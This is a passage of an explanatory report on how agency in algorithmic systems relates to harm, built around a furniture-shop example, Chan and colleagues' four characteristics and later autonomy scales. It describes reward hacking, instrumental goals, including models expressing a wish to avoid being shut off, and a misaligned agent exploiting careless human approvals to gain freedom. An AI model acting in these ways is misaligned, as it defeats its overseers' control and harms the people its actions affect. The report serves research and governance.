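# How degrees of agency in algorithmic systems relate to kinds of harm

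## What agency, capability and harm mean here

An algorithmic system is software that makes or shapes decisions, together with the setting in which people deploy it. Examples include a program that scores loan applicants, a video site's recommendations, a trading bot, and a chatbot with access to a company's email. Agency, as researchers use the word for such systems, is the degree to which a system pursues goals by choosing its own actions. Some researchers hold that both the amount and the kind of harm change as agency rises. Others think that what a system can do is a better guide to its dangers, or that the people who build, own and run it matter more than either. Several of these terms also have everyday meanings that differ from the technical ones.

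### One model, four deployments

The owner of a small furniture shop might use a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more text, in four ways. First, she asks it which chairs suit a small balcony, and it answers. Next, she asks for an email announcing a spring sale, and it writes a draft, which she corrects and sends herself. Later, she connects it to the shop's mail account, and the software shows her each email and sends it once she clicks to approve. Finally, she gives it the customer list, an advertising budget and permission to change prices, tells it to raise sales by a fifth within the month, and goes on holiday.

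The campaign is plausible. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) lists managing entire sales pipelines among the business uses of AI agents. Kolt calls language models "copilots", which produce content on request, and agents "autopilots", which act on the user's behalf. But the shop uses the same model to answer the question and to run the campaign, so the difference lies outside the model.

Capability is what a system can do, and people usually measure it by performance on tasks. The model's capability is the same throughout, so if it can write a persuasive email during the campaign, it could have written one as a draft. Its propensities, meaning what it tends to do, are also the same, but their consequences differ. Suppose the model tends to invent details and describes an indoor chair as weatherproof. The owner deletes the sentence from the draft, but in the campaign four thousand customers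 read it. Some propensities may not show until a deployment allows them to, since a tendency to cut corners to meet a target can hardly appear in one answer about balcony chairs.

The owner did change the model's affordances, which are the opportunities to act that a deployment gives a system. In this case they were a mail account, a budget and control over prices. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, makes the same distinction. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, companies that follow the code must consider a model's capabilities, its propensities (such as a tendency to hallucinate, or state falsehoods as fact) and its affordances (such as access to tools).

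She also gave the system more autonomy, the degree to which it operates without human direction or supervision. Autonomy is narrower than agency. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of factory robots, many of which run for long periods without an operator but stay within the factory and affect only the product they are making. The paper calls them autonomous but not agents. Autonomy is also hard to express as a single number. *Active Inference* (Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026) describes one robot that needs no help on an orderly factory floor but a great deal in a crowded public space, and another that finds its own way around but relies on people to set its goals.

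The campaign has more agency than the draft because the owner named a result and left the steps to the system. It scores higher on all four characteristics that Chan and colleagues use to grade agency: how far the system can reach a goal without being told how, how directly its actions take effect, how strongly its behaviour aims at a measurable objective, and how far ahead it plans.

### How software comes to pursue a goal

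A language model on its own takes in text and puts out text. Scaffolding is the software that developers build around it so that the text has effects. A simple version works as a loop. A program sends the model the goal and a record of what has happened so far, and the model's output names a next step. The program carries out that step with a tool such as a browser or a mail account, adds the result to the record, and calls the model again. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes recent AI agents as large general-purpose models with scaffolding for reasoning, memory and tool use. AutoGPT, an early example from 2023, did little more than chain calls to OpenAI's GPT-4 until it had finished a task.

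Scaffolding complicates the claim that capability stays constant across the four deployments. Without memory or tools the model cannot run a campaign, so a test of the bare model and a test of the whole system measure different things. This difficulty also arises in the EU code's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A recital in the Future of Life Institute's online edition states that the chapter applies to providers of models and not to AI systems, but also that those providers should take account of the system architecture, the other software around the model and the computing power available when it runs. Anyone who sorts risks by capability therefore has to specify whether they mean the model's capability or the system's.

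Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and reward. The program observes its situation and takes an action, then observes the new situation and receives a number called the reward. Over many rounds it shifts towards actions that bring more total reward. The total is usually r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With one step a day, a sale thirty days away counts for about 4% as much as a sale today if γ is 0.9, and about 74% as much if γ is 0.99. The choice of γ therefore helps to set the system's planning horizon, which is how far into the future it optimises for the consequences of its actions.

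Designers have to express a reward as a number. People's goals are seldom numbers, so designers use a proxy objective, a measurable target that stands in for the real goal, such as clicks for satisfaction. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig give an example in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. A robot vacuum cleaner scored by the amount of dirt it picks up in an eight-hour shift can get the best score by cleaning the floor, dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. Scoring well on the objective in a way that its designers did not intend is called reward hacking. Russell and Norvig propose rewarding the clean floor itself. Plain instructions can have the same flaw. For example, the shop's system could meet its target by selling chairs below cost, or by pressuring people into orders that they will cancel the following month.

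### Accounts of agency

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) treated agency as a question of prediction. He imagined a person playing chess against a computer. In principle, the player could predict the computer's next move from the physics of its circuits (the physical stance) or from its program, assuming it runs as designed (the design stance). Neither method is practical against a good chess program, even for the people who wrote it. The player's best hope is the intentional stance, which means assuming that the computer has the goal of winning and information about the board, and predicting that it will make the most rational move given both. This method doesn't depend on whether the computer really has beliefs and desires.

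One objection is that the method fits anything. Dennett (1981) raised it himself in *True Believers* with the example of a lectern, which could be described as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will not move, but Dennett replied that everyone knew that already, so the beliefs and desires add no predictive power. They add a great deal with people, animals and chess computers. Whether the stance succeeds is an objective fact, even though observers can choose whether to adopt it. The sales campaign easily passes this test of predictive power, because someone who wants to know what the system will do on the 28th of the month, with sales still short of the target, will learn more by asking what would sell chairs quickly than by inspecting the model's parameters.

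Computer scientists have mostly worked with a simpler idea of agency. For Russell and Norvig, an agent is anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. For each possible history of perceptions, a rational agent selects the action that it can expect to maximise its performance measure, given that history and its built-in knowledge. The performance measure comes from outside the agent, usually from its designer, so an agent can be perfectly rational and still do something nobody wanted, as the vacuum cleaner does. In Russell and Norvig's usage, an agent lacks "autonomy" to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of what it perceives and learns. Their example is a dung beetle that loses its ball of dung on the way home and still goes through the motions of plugging the nest.

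Economists came to the subject through delegation. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) defined an agency relationship as a contract under which a principal engages an agent to perform a service and delegates some decisions to the agent. If both look after their own interests, the agent will not always do what is best for the principal. Jensen and Meckling divided the resulting cost into the principal's spending on monitoring, the agent's spending on guarantees of good conduct (bonding), and a residual loss, which is what the principal still loses because the agent's decisions diverge from the principal's interests. In the furniture shop, the owner is monitoring each time she clicks "approve", which takes time. When she leaves for the month, she saves that time but risks a larger residual loss.

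The parallel is useful but loose. Jensen and Meckling were describing people with their own interests, whereas a program's behaviour can diverge from its user's wishes merely because the objective was a poor proxy or the instruction was incomplete. Kolt discusses a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months from an investment of $100,000. The instruction does not specify which platforms are acceptable, when the agent should ask for consent, or whether it may delegate work to other agents. Kolt also doubts that the standard remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on systems that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale.

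Jensen and Meckling also warned that a firm is not an individual, and that people who ask about its motives and intentions mistake the outcome of many contracts for the will of a person. The warning applies to software too, and critics of the idea of machine agency make a similar complaint.

### Why a matter of degree, and why not consciousness

None of these accounts sharply separates agents from non-agents. Russell and Norvig call the notion of an agent a tool for analysing systems, not a way to divide the world into agents and everything else. One can describe a pocket calculator as an agent that displays "4" on perceiving "2 + 2 =", but that doesn't help anyone understand calculators. Dennett starts with a thermostat, to which one might grant half a dozen crude beliefs, and gradually adds an eye that recognises shivering occupants, an ear, some geography from which to infer that Winnipeg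 in December is cold, and the ability to choose a boiler fuel and buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer. No single addition turns it into an agent, though the original mechanism could just as well control the level of a water tank and the final one is hard to imagine doing anything except keeping its room warm.

A yes-or-no definition also has a practical drawback, because it would have to draw a line somewhere among the shop's four deployments and would then ignore differences between deployments on the same side. An owner who reads every email before approving it and one who approves three hundred a day unread use the same software, but their deployments are effectively different.

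Wilson and colleagues argue that the usual criteria for agency, autonomy and goal-directedness, are not enough. They also require that a system's actions rest on something like beliefs and desires and follow rationally from them, and that an observer can trace the actions back to those internal states. They still treat agency as a matter of degree. In a simulated maze, they distinguish zero, intermediate and high agency using a measure called empowerment, which is roughly how much a system's choice of action can affect what it will observe next. Their models have explicit beliefs and preferences that a researcher can read off. Most deployed systems do not, so the usual behavioural criteria are easier to apply when comparing harms across many kinds of software.

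This report leaves out consciousness because the comparison does not depend on it. A customer who buys a "weatherproof" chair that rain then ruins loses the same money whether or not the system that wrote the email experiences anything. Dennett likewise applied the intentional stance to systems whether or not they were conscious or moral agents. Chan and colleagues explicitly exclude both subjects and insist that calling a system agentic does not shift moral responsibility from people to software.

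### Harms and wrongs

*Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs* (Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark, 2024) reports that most articles on algorithmic harm never define harm. Those that do tend to follow the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, who defines a harm as a setback to someone's interests that leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. A wrong is unjust treatment. The two often occur together, but an employee is harmed without being wronged when an automated system justifiably selects her for a layoff. A biased hiring algorithm wrongs a qualified applicant when it rejects her for belonging to a protected group, but it may not harm her if she disliked the company and had already accepted a better offer.

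Feinberg's definition has known problems. It misses a harm that prevents a greater one, because the victim is no worse off than she would otherwise have been. People who have learned to expect little may not notice that their interests have suffered. Critics also find such accounts too focused on individuals, which is a serious limitation when software affects millions of people slightly.

Diberardino and colleagues discuss a case in which harm and wrong do coincide, the commercial algorithm that Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied in a large American hospital system. The algorithm assigned extra care using the cost of patients' past care as a measure of how ill they were, which disadvantaged Black patients. This proxy objective caused serious harm even though the system had very little agency, since it only produced a prediction and did no planning. Any claim that harm rises with agency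 has to allow for such cases.

An earthquake can harm people but cannot wrong them, although whoever put up shoddy buildings may have wronged them. If agency does not imply moral responsibility, people are likewise the ones who commit any wrongs that algorithmic systems bring about. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a system causes harm but no person seems to meet the usual conditions for blame.

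Harms also differ in how they spread and when they arrive. If the shop's system charges a customer twice, the harm is immediate and affects only her. A systemic harm spreads through a society or market, often as the sum of many small effects. Chan and colleagues cite reporting from 2022 that a single rent-setting algorithm might have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States, though each recommended rent could have looked reasonable on its own. A delayed harm appears long after the decision that caused it, as when screening software misses a tumour that a doctor finds two years later. Delay and spread are separate properties, since the missed tumour harms only one patient, but Chan and colleagues usually treat them together. They also concede that many of the systemic and delayed harms attributed to social media involve no algorithm trained to act over long periods.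 Determining whether such harms become more common or more severe as agency rises therefore requires evidence beyond the definitions.

### Three ways to sort the risks

Chan and colleagues focus on agency, so they think the month-long campaign deserves more scrutiny than the draft email, even though both use the same model. The EU's AI Act focuses mainly on capability, since the chairs who led the drafting of the *Safety & Security Chapter* read the Act as limiting systemic risk to risk specific to models that match or exceed the most advanced models in capability. Critics such as Deborah Johnson, Mario Verdicchio and Daniel Leufer focus on the people and institutions in control, because they think that talking about what machines do by themselves hides the human decisions behind those machines.

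## The argument that harm grows with four characteristics of agency

Chan and colleagues presented their argument in June 2023 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Much research in that field had documented harms from systems already in use, but they wanted to anticipate harms from systems that developers were only starting to release. They expected developers to keep building systems with more agency, and some kinds of harm to grow as a result. They also distinguished agency from mistakes and bugs, arguing that a system without bugs can still do serious damage because its developers never fully controlled how it would reach its goal.

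### The four characteristics

Underspecification is the degree to which a system can accomplish a goal given by its operators or designers without being told concretely how. Directness of impact is the degree to which the system's actions affect the world without human mediation or intervention. Goal-directedness is the degree to which the system acts as if it were designed or trained to achieve a particular quantifiable objective. Long-term planning is the degree to which the system is designed or trained to make decisions that depend on one another over time in pursuit of a goal, or to make predictions over a long time horizon.

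Chan and colleagues attribute more agency to a system the more of these four characteristics it has, particularly in combination, but they offer no formula for combining them. A system that scores higher than another on all four therefore counts as having more agency, but the ranking is unclear when each system scores higher on some.

Their example is compiling a literature review. With a search engine, the user types queries, opens promising results, reads the papers, checks their bibliographies for more, records what matters and edits the text. A system with more agency takes only the topic and works through the literature on the web by itself. WebGPT, an OpenAI model that could browse the web, did this to some extent. With such a system, the user no longer needs to specify which papers are relevant and may no longer be able to do so.

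Underspecification increases most in this example, because the user gives the system a topic instead of a series of queries. Long-term planning also increases, because each paper the system opens affects which one it should look for next. Goal-directedness probably changes less, because a search engine already ranks pages by a measurable score. Directness increases in the intermediate steps, because nobody approves the choice of papers, although a person still reads the finished review. If the system overlooks a whole body of research, that person may have no way to notice.

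Chan and colleagues regard autonomy as closest to directness of impact, though it overlaps somewhat with the other characteristics. They call factory robots autonomous but not agents because the robots affect only the product. This reason fits their scheme awkwardly, since none of the four characteristics concerns how far a system's effects spread, and a robot's weld takes effect with no human in between. A better reason would be that engineers typically specify a welding robot's movements in advance, which leaves it little to choose or plan. Strictly, that gives the robot very little agency rather than none.

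They also separate their subject from earlier research on automated decision-making, in which algorithms make decisions or enact policies without human intervention, for example in courts and public services. They accept that such algorithms can cause similar diffuse and long-term harms. But they put more emphasis on people specifying the task without specifying how to do it, and they focus on systems that can make decisions in open-ended environments over long periods, such as those built with reinforcement learning. They argue that earlier researchers had not concentrated on these systems because few had been deployed to the public. However, they also report that Meta, YouTube and Spotify had already put recommenders of this kind into live products, so the two subjects partly overlap.

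### How each class of harm would come about

Chan and colleagues argue that systemic and delayed harm can come from a system that makes many low-stakes decisions, such as rent-setting software. No single decision seems worth reviewing, but the total effect can be destructive, long-lasting and hard to fix. Agency adds another way for such harm to arise. A recommender that optimises for the next click has to work with its users' existing tastes, but one that optimises for engagement over several months can also raise its score by changing those tastes. That this behaviour would score well doesn't establish that deployed recommenders behave that way.

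Another class of harm is the loss of collective self-governance, a community's capacity to decide together how it is governed. A system's agency threatens this capacity by making delegation attractive. A society might hand tax policy to a system outright. Separate groups might also gradually delegate one function after another because the system performs each more cheaply, and the danger might never be large enough to worry any one group.

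Algorithmic systems would be hard to control after people hand power to them. Designers struggle to specify a correct objective, and a system trained successfully on a correct one may still behave completely differently in a new environment. A long series of decisions is also difficult to understand, because explaining any one decision leaves out the plan behind it. The paper cites the philosopher Seth Lazar, who argues that self-governance requires people to understand why those in power decide as they do, and that their consent loses its moral force if they cannot. A system that set sensible tax rates for reasons nobody could follow would still fail this requirement. The paper insists that handing over power is a collective human choice and is not inevitable.

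Power could also concentrate in a few people. Chan and colleagues take the term "coding elite" from Jenna Burrell and Marion Fourcade, who use it for the loose group of software developers, technology executives, investors and computer science professors who control the algorithms underlying the digital world. It is in some ways easier to make a system more agentic by increasing its scale than by finding new ideas, and companies already produced most large-scale results in machine learning. Large industrial laboratories would therefore probably deploy the most agentic systems and profit most from them. These systems could also extend the elite's reach by taking on work that software could not do in 2023, such as running a business or deciding national economic policy.

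The argument from scale depends as much on money as on agency, since any technology that only a few companies can afford to build would concentrate power in a similar way. But later evidence supports the prediction of dependence on a few companies. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent AI agents, almost all of which relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. A price change, an outage or a fault in one family could affect many products at once, although nine of the 30 agents let customers choose between model providers.

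The last class consists of harms that nobody has identified yet, and the authors expect reward hacking and instrumental goals to be possible sources. Their example of reward hacking is a system trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which left the course and drove in circles forever, scoring highly without finishing the race. The same behaviour could be extremely damaging in finance, health care or law, and designers might release a system despite knowing the risk if other people would suffer the harm. The authors also cite a 2022 study by Pan and others, which found that larger models or longer training can abruptly increase reward hacking, because more capable models are better at finding unforeseen ways to score. This finding supports focusing on capability at least as much as on agency.

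An instrumental goal is one that helps to achieve another goal. Systems with very different goals might all pursue money or power over other people, because both are useful for so many purposes. The evidence in 2023 came from Perez and others (2022), who found that further reinforcement learning can make a language model more likely to express a wish to gain wealth or to persuade its operator not to shut it off. Chan and colleagues treat this as some evidence about agency because reinforcement learning "plausibly" increases agency, though they assume this rather than measure it. They also warn that expressing a goal is different from pursuing it in the world.

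### Which characteristic leads to which harm

Chan and colleagues mostly attribute these harms to "increasingly agentic systems" in general and do not assign each harm to one characteristic. In the table below, "argued" means that they name or plainly describe the characteristic and connect it to the harm. "Inferred" means that the reader has to make the connection.

| Harm | Underspecification | Directness of impact | Goal-directedness | Long-term planning |
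|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic and delayed harm | Inferred: the system may choose a method whose side effects nobody assessed | Inferred: many small decisions take effect without review | Argued: changing users can raise the metric that the system optimises | Argued: over a long horizon, changing users pays off |
| Power passing from humans to systems | Argued: people delegate more to systems that need fewer instructions | Argued: people delegate more to systems that need less intervention | Argued: a correct objective is hard to specify | Argued: explaining one decision does not explain the plan |
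| Power concentrating in a coding elite | Inferred: owners need fewer experts to work out methods | Inferred: owners need fewer staff to carry out decisions | Inferred: whoever sets the objective steers the system | Inferred: running a business requires long plans |
| Reward hacking | Inferred: freedom over methods includes freedom to exploit the score | Inferred: nobody stops the exploit before it takes effect | Argued: the system exploits the measure that it pursues | Inferred: longer plans offer more ways to exploit the score |
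| Instrumental goals | Inferred: the system may adopt subgoals that nobody listed | Inferred: a subgoal does damage once the system can act on it | Argued: money and power help with many different goals | Argued: training of a kind that builds long-horizon agents increased such statements |

By this count, the authors argue for nine of the twenty links. Four of the nine involve goal-directedness and only one involves directness of impact. This is surprising, because the lack of a human check is the most obvious difference between the furniture shop's month-long campaign and its draft email. In the row on the coding elite, the authors argue from agency as a whole and from the cost of scale. The table treats the characteristics separately, but the authors think they matter most in combination. For example, a system that pursues a flawed measure does little harm if a person reviews each step,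 but a good deal more if nobody does.

### Why developers would build such systems

Chan and colleagues name four incentives or conditions that favour systems with more agency. The first is profit. Such systems need less human labour, and because nobody dictates their methods, they can search a wider range of solutions and may find better ones. They cite move 37, a confusing move that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in its winning match against the champion Lee Sedol. The same freedom led to the boat driving in circles, so designers can't easily remove the risk without losing the benefit.

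The second is military advantage. If one country's armed forces adopted systems that were not limited by the speed of human decisions, others might feel forced to follow, which could create an unsafe race. The third is scientific curiosity and prestige, which attract researchers, help companies recruit them and let governments display their country's abilities. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said in 2015 that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet", even though he believed that political systems would use AI to terrorise people.

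The fourth condition is a lack of regulatory barriers. In 2023 the EU's draft AI Act classified systems by how they used data and the setting in which they were deployed, and Britain planned to regulate applications sector by sector. Neither approach specifically covered the development of agentic systems. This has partly changed. The EU now asks companies, in its code of practice, to consider a model's affordances, and California and New York have passed laws that cover developers of the most advanced models.

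Agency may also increase without anyone intending it. Training can induce emergent behaviour, which no designer explicitly built in, and Chan and colleagues speak of emergent agency when such behaviour makes a system more agentic. For example, language models learn only to predict text, yet they can imitate the people who wrote it. Adding "let's think step-by-step" to a request greatly improved their sequential reasoning, which is useful for long tasks. If general improvements in capability can increase agency, a developer may increase it by accident, and it becomes harder to tell whether agency or capability is responsible for a harm.

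The authors anticipated the charge that they were exaggerating progress. They conceded that earlier AI researchers had been overoptimistic, that language models planned poorly and that benchmarks can mislead. They claimed only that larger models, more data and more computing power would probably produce appreciably more agentic systems without any major breakthrough. They did not predict systems far more agentic than those already in development. A related objection was that companies would hesitate to deploy systems that often failed. They replied that hype and investment were stronger forces, and pointed to repeated cycles in which companies deployed faulty systems and harm followed.

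Another charge was technological determinism, the view that technology develops inevitably and determines how society changes. Critics fear that talk of inevitability excuses developers, discourages regulation and neglects the social and cultural causes of harm. The authors answered that a person can campaign to ban some systems while also researching how to make them less harmful in case the campaign fails. This addresses the concern about inevitability but does little to address the neglect of social causes. Their list of incentives addresses that better, because profit, military rivalry and prestige are social causes, and governments can change some of them.

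### Deployment since 2023

Their expectations about deployment have largely come true. In *The AI Agent Index*, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) used the four characteristics to decide which systems to include, and counted 67 by the end of 2024. Developers deployed about half of these in the last six months of that year. A year later, Staufer and colleagues applied stricter criteria and found that 24 of their 30 agents had launched or gained major agentic features in 2024 or 2025.

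In 2023 Chan and colleagues described ACT-1, a system still in development that could reportedly find and buy an item online from a single text command. By December 2026 consumers could use a service that did this. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that OpenAI had opened its Dots assistants, which can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, to subscribers paying $20 a month. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the assistants can take on "ongoing responsibilities" and are on by default for its large business customers. Some human checks remain, as in OpenAI's example of an assistant that notices a $300 price drop on a recently bought television but starts a refund request only after the user approves.

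The authors also expected developers to overcome the systems' limitations or to ignore them under pressure to deploy. Both have happened to some extent. Poor planning was a serious weakness in 2023, but Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) cites an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that the company's Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, with a 50% success rate, tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (METR, November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that public models were improving rapidly at skills relevant to AI research and development, and that these skills were becoming harder to measure. Public information on safety has not kept up. Staufer and colleagues found no published internal safety results for 25 of their 30 agents, though some developers may have run tests without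 publishing them.

Timaite and Castelle, by contrast, predicted in *Agents without Agency* that 2025 would not be "the year of the AI agent". Their test was whether people would consistently hold the software itself accountable for what it did. The prediction looks wrong if measured by adoption, since 62% of respondents to a mid-2025 McKinsey survey reported that their organisations were at least experimenting with agents, but adoption doesn't show whether people hold the software accountable.

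Users have given agents less autonomy than the products allow. Anthropic analysed millions of interactions with its Claude models and found that in Claude Code, its programming agent, the median stretch of work without a human lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions. Users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%, though experienced users also interrupted the agent more often.

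Anthropic estimated that 73% of tool uses in other companies' software that used Claude had a human involved in some way, and that only 0.8% of tool uses were irreversible. Nearly half were for software engineering, while finance and other business uses each made up a few per cent at most. These estimates come from one company, which used Claude to classify the data, and they predate the wide release of assistants such as Dots. They suggest that by early 2026 agency had increased most in programming, where people can undo many mistakes, and much less in the high-stakes sectors that worried Chan and colleagues.

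### Remedies and the agency threshold

Auditors usually examine systems after deployment, which is too late to prevent harm. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend running small experiments and simulations first. They argue that harm in a simulation warrants further research, but that the absence of harm does not show that a system is safe. They also support "reward reports", which record what a system appears to optimise for, and want researchers to develop measures of agency so that others can test whether it is associated with harm.

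Their proposals for governments include limits on computing power, which would slow the growth of agency but require tracking that threatens privacy. They also discuss democratic control over data and a regulator that would examine each algorithm before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with drugs. Their most distinctive suggestion is an agency threshold above which governments could bar systems from some uses in consequential sectors such as energy, the military, finance, health care and criminal justice.

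They do not say where the threshold should lie or how to calculate a system's level, and both questions are difficult. A regulator would have to decide whether a trading program that acts instantly but plans nothing has more agency than a planning system whose every proposal goes to a committee. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) is a step towards an answer because it provides a formal measure and methods for computing it, but it covers only one of the four characteristics. Giving a product a single score is also difficult. Staufer and colleagues point out that ChatGPT Agent uses the same interface to answer simple questions and to act on websites by itself, so a regulator might have to assess each use or set of permissions instead of the product.

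Timaite and Castelle argue that agency is something people attribute to one another, or to machines, in particular social situations, so it makes no sense to say that a model has more or less of it. If they are right, a law should probably avoid the word "agency". It could still refer to the underlying facts, such as whether a person approves each payment, because these do not depend on whether anyone regards the software as an agent.

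Developers could also limit agency when they design a system. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes restricting a system's affordances and removing its goal-directedness. The paper's reasoning is that a language model has no goals while it is only learning the patterns of human text, and typically acquires them when developers train it further to follow instructions and please human raters. This approach would apply in every sector, whereas a threshold would leave highly agentic systems legal outside protected sectors.

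An agency threshold would also miss some serious harms inside the protected sectors. The American hospital algorithm that disadvantaged Black patients only produced a prediction, so it would have fallen below almost any threshold. A regulator that examined every algorithm before release could at least have questioned the algorithm's use of past costs as a measure of illness.

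## Later scales of agency and the risks they attach to each level

An agency threshold needs a scale, and researchers have proposed several since 2023. Some are ladders, which sort systems into numbered levels, as the car industry does for driving automation. Others are profiles, which score a system separately on several dimensions. Ladders are the older design. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risks of agents that organisations build for themselves, traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea machinery remotely.

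Three of the main successors to Chan and colleagues' four characteristics are scales with ordered levels. *Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023) grades the role an AI system takes when it works with a person. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) instead grades the role left to the user. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) grades how much of a program's execution an AI model controls.

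The other three are profiles. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI white paper, divides "agenticness" into four components. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use four different dimensions, and *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) uses five.

| Scale | What it measures | Form | Risk at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
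| Shavit and colleagues | Goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability, independent execution | Four continuous dimensions | None for particular steps; fixed restrictions may work less well as agenticness increases |
| Morris and colleagues | The AI system's role alongside a person | Six levels, 0 to 5 | 1: loss of skills, disrupted industries. 2: over-trust, radicalisation, targeted manipulation. 3: treating AI as human, rapid social change. 4: mass job losses, society-wide ennui. 5: misalignment, concentrated power |
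| Mitchell and colleagues | The model's control over the program's flow | Five levels | Separate risks for 14 values; for accuracy, they run from errors that people easily correct to invented scenarios that nobody can check |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity, generality | Four dimensions, each with grades 0 to 5 | Higher efficacy means more potential harm; higher grades elsewhere call for closer oversight, harder checks or broader rules |
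| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | Five levels | Mainly at the top. 4: careless approval, stored passwords. 5: errors that compound unchecked |
| Bent | Environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, temporal coherence, learning and adaptation, autonomy | Minimum criteria, then five dimensions with three grades each | None |

### The roles of person and machine

Morris and colleagues first rate AI systems by capability, meaning how well they perform compared with skilled adults and how wide a range of tasks they can do. The ratings measure progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most cognitive work. Greater capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy, though designers need not choose the highest level available. At Level 1 a person controls the task and uses AI for mundane parts of it, such as checking grammar. At Level 2 the AI does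 substantial work when someone asks for it. At Level 3 the person and the AI are equals, at Level 4 the AI leads, and at Level 5 it works by itself.

As the levels rise, the risks in this scheme change in kind more than they grow in size. Morris and colleagues offer them as examples and don't rank them by severity. They place radicalisation and targeted manipulation at Level 2, where one of their example systems is a sophisticated recommender. Such a recommender can influence millions of people who have only opened an app, so a low level doesn't guarantee that the harm will be small. They also expect some risks to fall as capability rises. A general system at their "Expert" level would probably make fewer mistakes in carrying out tasks than a weaker one, but it would put more people out of work.

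Feng and colleagues describe one agent, with the same model and tools, at five levels of autonomy. At each level, a user asks it how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

- **Level 1, operator:** the user plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on request.
- **Level 2, collaborator:** they draw up the plan together and divide the work, and the user can take over any part of it.
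- **Level 3, consultant:** the agent plans and does the research but asks for the user's advice. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over.
- **Level 4, approver:** the agent returns only when it is stuck or needs approval for a consequential action.
- **Level 5, observer:** the user can read a log of the agent's activity and press an emergency off-switch.

The labels can mislead readers who compare the two ladders. Morris and colleagues use "consultant" for an AI that waits for a person to call on it, while Feng and colleagues use it for a person whom the AI consults.

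Feng and colleagues recommend Level 1 for high-stakes expert work and Level 4 for tasks with many minor decisions. They worry that users at Level 4 will approve requests without reading them, and that a misaligned agent, one whose objective conflicts with its user's, could exploit this to gain more freedom. At Level 5, small errors can build up over many steps, but Feng and colleagues still see a case for it when the material is so complex that human intervention would make the result worse, or when the agent works in a closed environment where it cannot affect the outside world.

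One of their examples shows how little a difference in level can matter. Some AI companies treat an agent's ability to earn money on its own as a warning sign. A Level 5 agent might pass a test of this ability while a Level 4 agent fails because it stops to ask for approval. But if the Level 4 agent needs only one click from a user to start earning, the two are about equally risky.

Feng and colleagues want independent bodies to issue "autonomy certificates" that state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. An evaluator would set a pass mark and run the agent alone. An agent that passed would count as Level 5. If it failed, the evaluator would add approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until it passed. The resulting level is an imperfect guide to risk, because a clumsy agent that needs a lot of help gets a lower level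 than a competent one. The clumsy agent will probably make more mistakes if its owner leaves it unsupervised, so the certificate protects people only if someone enforces the limit.

*Agent-initiated socio-technical reconfiguration* grades agents by what their architecture makes possible, especially how far they could change the way they are organised, rather than by their permissions or behaviour. An agent at the top level may therefore behave like one at the bottom, just as an employee with full administrator rights may use them only for routine work. Its reason for grading this way is that nobody can guarantee that permissions and monitoring will hold a capable agent below the level its architecture allows. Feng and colleagues' scale better describes how agents are deployed today, while an architectural scale gives more warning of what might happen if an agent's controls failed.

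### Who controls the program's flow

Programmers determine the steps an ordinary program follows. Mitchell and colleagues grade systems by how much a model determines those steps instead. At the lowest level, the simple processor, the program displays the model's output, which does not affect what the program does next. A router lets the model choose between branches that people have written, such as passing a customer's email to refunds or to sales. With a tool call, the model chooses a tool and its inputs, for instance to look up a particular order. A multi-step agent also decides whether to continue and what to do next, although people still determine which functions exist. A fully autonomous agent writes and runs new code.

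This ladder ranks the furniture shop's deployments differently from Feng and colleagues'. When the owner approves each email before the software sends it, the model only supplies text, so the system is a simple processor. Feng and colleagues would class her as an approver, one level below the top. When she goes on holiday, she becomes an observer, which is Feng and colleagues' highest level, but Mitchell and colleagues would probably class the campaign as only a multi-step agent unless it can write and run its own code.

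To connect levels with risks, Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about agents from research, product pages, industry surveys and news reports, and sorted the benefits and risks under 14 values. Their conclusions are arguments about what greater autonomy would do, since they did not count accidents or run experiments. They found three patterns.

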